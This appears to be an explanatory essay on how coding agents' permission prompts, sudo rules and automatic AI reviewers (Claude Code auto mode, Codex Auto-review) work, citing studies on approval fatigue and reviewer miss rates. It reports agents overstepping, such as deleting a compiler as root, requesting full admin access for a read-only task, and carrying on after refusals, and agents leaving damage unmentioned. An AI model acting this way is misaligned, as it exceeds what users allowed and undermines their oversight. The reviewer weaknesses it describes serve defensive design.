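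People did much better in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. It may have helped that the sessions were short and that the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

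Another group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on each action individually. This could be partly because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But the group also blocked less overreach in total, so showing people fewer prompts doesn't by itself make them more careful.

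Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who reviewed code carefully, 61% said the same. A developer can therefore check every line of an agent's code and still carelessly approve the sudo command that replaced the compiler, since that command leaves no trace in the code.

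In Salerno, Gao and colleagues' *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of the surveyed practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant root or sudo access. If they act as they say, q is higher for sudo than for the average prompt. However, both surveys rely on self-reports, and few people notice every prompt they skim.

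### Fewer and better prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts because commands that can do little harm can run without approval. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported 84% fewer prompts in its internal use of Claude Code's sandbox. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and only the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode.

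*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares several policies for when to ask for approval, using a simulation with an assumed rate of fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the ones that remain are "the ones that matter". The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions, so the simulation can't show which policy is best.

Developers also can't judge what a prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains.

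Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how. For the deletion of the Command Line Tools, a useful prompt would show that git and the compiler will stop working, that reinstalling them requires someone at the screen, and whether Software Update offers a newer version. The developer could then refuse without knowing what is in `/Library/Developer`.

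### Automatic approval

In automatic approval, a second model reviews commands instead of the user. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for this. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and by 12 November every interactive session started in it unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI released Auto-review, the equivalent for Codex, in April 2026.

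Claude Code first applies the user's rules and lets through actions such as reading files and editing code in the project. Everything else, including shell commands that no rule covers, goes to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Anthropic removes Claude's own messages and the output of its commands, so Claude's explanations can't influence the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when this material was included. It caught the most when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

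OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

On the Mac with outdated tools, Claude Code's classifier would receive a request to install a package and a proposal to delete the compiler as root, but not Homebrew's message recommending the deletion. That could be an advantage, since the message might make an unnecessary deletion look reasonable. But the classifier couldn't tell whether the build needed newer tools. OpenAI's reviewer would have the message and could check the installed version, but it could also be misled by Homebrew's recommendation, as the agent was.

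#### How often the judges are wrong

A judge can err by blocking a harmless action (a false alarm) or by allowing one the user didn't authorise (a miss). Both companies published measurements, but used different kinds of test set.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 0.9% of a sample of requests that OpenAI users had approved |
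| Misses on overeager actions | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the OpenAI figures as the percentages that the reviewer approved or caught. Anthropic took its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, while OpenAI's cases were synthetic, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's miss rate is also wide, roughly 9% to 30%, because there were so few cases.

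Anthropic's figures also show that reducing interruptions lets more overeager actions through. Its classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that errs towards blocking. Alone, it blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. When the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, reasoning before it decides. This second stage reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rise to 17%.

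In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the repository's history. The classifier could make the same mistake if a user asked an agent to "fix the compiler" and the agent proposed to delete the compiler. Yan cites another test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

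Because overeager actions are uncommon, even a judge with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless actions than overeager ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager, a judge with Anthropic's error rates stops about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. Claude Code therefore returns the denial to the agent, which can try a safer approach, and involves the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

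#### Comparing the judge with a person

Anthropic ran the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment through auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more dangerous commands than a person who clicks through prompts, but much weaker evidence that it catches more than a careful developer who sees one sudo prompt a day.

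Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as graded by a model, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. A text rule could hardly have caught this, because assigning a role was part of the task and only the role Claude chose was excessive.

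Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Like text rules, most judges evaluate a command before it runs, without observing its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which removes temporary build files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't shown in the command. The paper's system, Caper, takes a snapshot of a container, runs the command there and gives the judge a short report of what changed. If the judge refuses, Caper restores the snapshot.

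On tasks that hid a harmful action inside an ordinary tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. The comparison with auto mode is imperfect because the researchers used a different model as its classifier. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the container, so it disables the network. It also would not help with a compiler on the developer's own Mac.

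### Saved permissions

A developer who saves the answer to an approval prompt is also deciding about later commands they haven't seen. Someone who approves a harmless Python script and saves a rule for `python` has also approved every Python program the agent writes later. One of those programs could delete files or call sudo, and the gate would allow it because the command that starts it matches the same rule.

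Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which it considers essentially equivalent. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let every command beginning with `python` run outside the sandbox. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

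As *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) puts it, always-allow choices reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

Under the cost rule, a saved answer can be wrong even when the original answer was right, because the developer considered p and L for the command on the screen, but the saved answer applies to later commands with different values. The developer may also have saved the answer because they were tired. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

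Auto mode suspends allow rules that it identifies as broad enough to permit arbitrary code, and restores them when the user switches to another mode. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests, over broad ones, such as one for `python`. The safest way to allow a sudo command is to approve it once without saving a rule.

### Fewer prompts or firmer limits

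Prompts cause the longest delays when nobody is there to answer. If an agent asks a question at midnight and the developer returns at eight, the prompt holds up a night's work instead of half a minute's. Prompts can also slow work during the day. One of Salerno's interviewees complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though the people who adopt it may have been more productive already.

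Too many prompts can also lead users to switch off every check. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode, according to Anthropic's figures. That risk is a good reason to stop asking about tests and file listings, but a much weaker reason to let sudo run unreviewed. If an agent is running overnight, the gate can refuse the sudo command, and the agent can continue with work that doesn't need it instead of waiting for approval, leaving the question for the user to answer in the morning.

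The argument for firm limits is that neither people nor models catch everything. A 17% miss rate is high if a command could destroy the only copy of something. The damage is also harder to repair when the agent doesn't mention it, as agents in the Cornell experiment often didn't. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic argues for fixed limits on files, network access and execution, and against relying solely on prompts or the model's safeguards.

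Firm limits also stop legitimate work. If 5% of sudo commands are unwanted, a ban blocks 19 wanted commands for each unwanted one. A blocked agent may also look for another way to do the same thing. One user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests, and then it stopped asking and carried on. The user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers suggest users should be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single command.

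How inconvenient a ban on sudo is depends on how much the developer then has to do by hand. Installing one system package a month is a small nuisance, but a ban makes the agent useless for configuring a new server, because nearly every step needs root.

### Four policies for sudo

A developer can block sudo entirely, require human approval each time, have a model approve or deny each command, or allow sudo only in a disposable machine. The table extends the earlier example, again assuming that 5% of sudo commands are unwanted. It shows the expected time lost per command, in minutes, for a mistake that takes two hours to repair and for one that destroys a week's work (2,400 minutes).

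| Policy | Assumption | Two-hour loss | One-week loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, for comparison | Every command runs | 6.0 | 120.0 |
| Always deny | The developer takes 2 minutes to run each wanted command | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Ask each time, attentive developer | Catches 50%, half a minute per prompt | 3.5 | 60.5 |
| Ask each time, tired developer | Catches 5%, half a minute per prompt | 6.2 | 114.5 |
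| Let a model judge | Misses 17%, false alarms on 0.4% | 1.0 | 20.4 |
| Allow in a disposable machine | A mistake costs 5 minutes of rebuilding | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model judge does better than a ban with the smaller loss, but the ban does far better with the larger one, because each harmful command the judge misses does more damage. The inputs to these calculations are invented, except for the judge's error rates and the tired developer's 5%, neither of which Anthropic measured specifically on sudo. The ranking also depends on the developer. If they paste the agent's refused command into a terminal without reading it, the ban protects them no better than a prompt they don't read.

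A rule that always denies sudo suits ordinary programming on a personal computer. Editing code and running tests rarely require root, and the computer holds files that the developer can't easily replace. The developer can install the occasional package by hand.

Asking for approval before each sudo command suits supervised system work, such as repairing a compiler with the agent's help. The developer is already paying attention, the task involves root access, and there are few enough commands to read each one. It works badly when the developer also gets dozens of prompts about harmless commands, so the gate should allow harmless commands automatically.

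A model judge suits long tasks on a development machine that the owner has backed up and can restore, but it is less suitable for production servers or anything irreplaceable. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes using automatic review with a mandatory sandbox, so the reviewer isn't the only protection. When Anthropic launched auto mode, *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise recommended using it in isolated environments.

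Disposable machines suit work that needs root repeatedly, such as testing an installer or building software overnight with many system packages. The table leaves out setup time, which may not be worthwhile for a single command. It also applies only if the agent can't reach anything valuable, such as a writable project folder. Anthropic warns that an isolated agent with network access can leak any data it can read.

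A developer can combine these policies, for example by denying sudo on the laptop and allowing it in a virtual machine. The developer then approves root access once, before the work starts, by moving the task to the virtual machine.

### Plans before the work and lists after it

A written plan lets the developer object to an unrequested change before the agent starts it. For a Homebrew installation, the plan could be to install the prebuilt bottle, report the installed and required tool versions if there isn't one, and run no administrator commands. If the plan instead includes deleting and reinstalling the compiler, the developer can see that this is too drastic for a small package. The developer is less likely to notice this when shown only the raw command, at the fortieth approval prompt.

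A plan can't anticipate every error, and the agent may discover the outdated tools only halfway through. It should then stop and revise the plan. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, some of whom step in when agents change more than requested. Of that group, 59% wanted a check-in when an agent departs from its plan, compared with 34% of the other developers. The gate still has to enforce the rule on sudo, because a plan is only text and can't stop an agent that decides its own departure is acceptable.

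A final list of system changes helps users catch anything the plan and the prompts missed. It should give each command that ran as root, what it changed, why the task needed it and how to reverse the change. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, but in Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

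The harness should compile the list from its own record of commands and from sudo's log, since an agent that writes it from memory may leave things out. Neither source shows everything a script did, so for a larger job it helps to record which packages are installed before and after, and compare the two. On the Mac, the entry could read "Command Line Tools 14.3 deleted, newer version installed". A developer who still needs the old version would then know which one to download.
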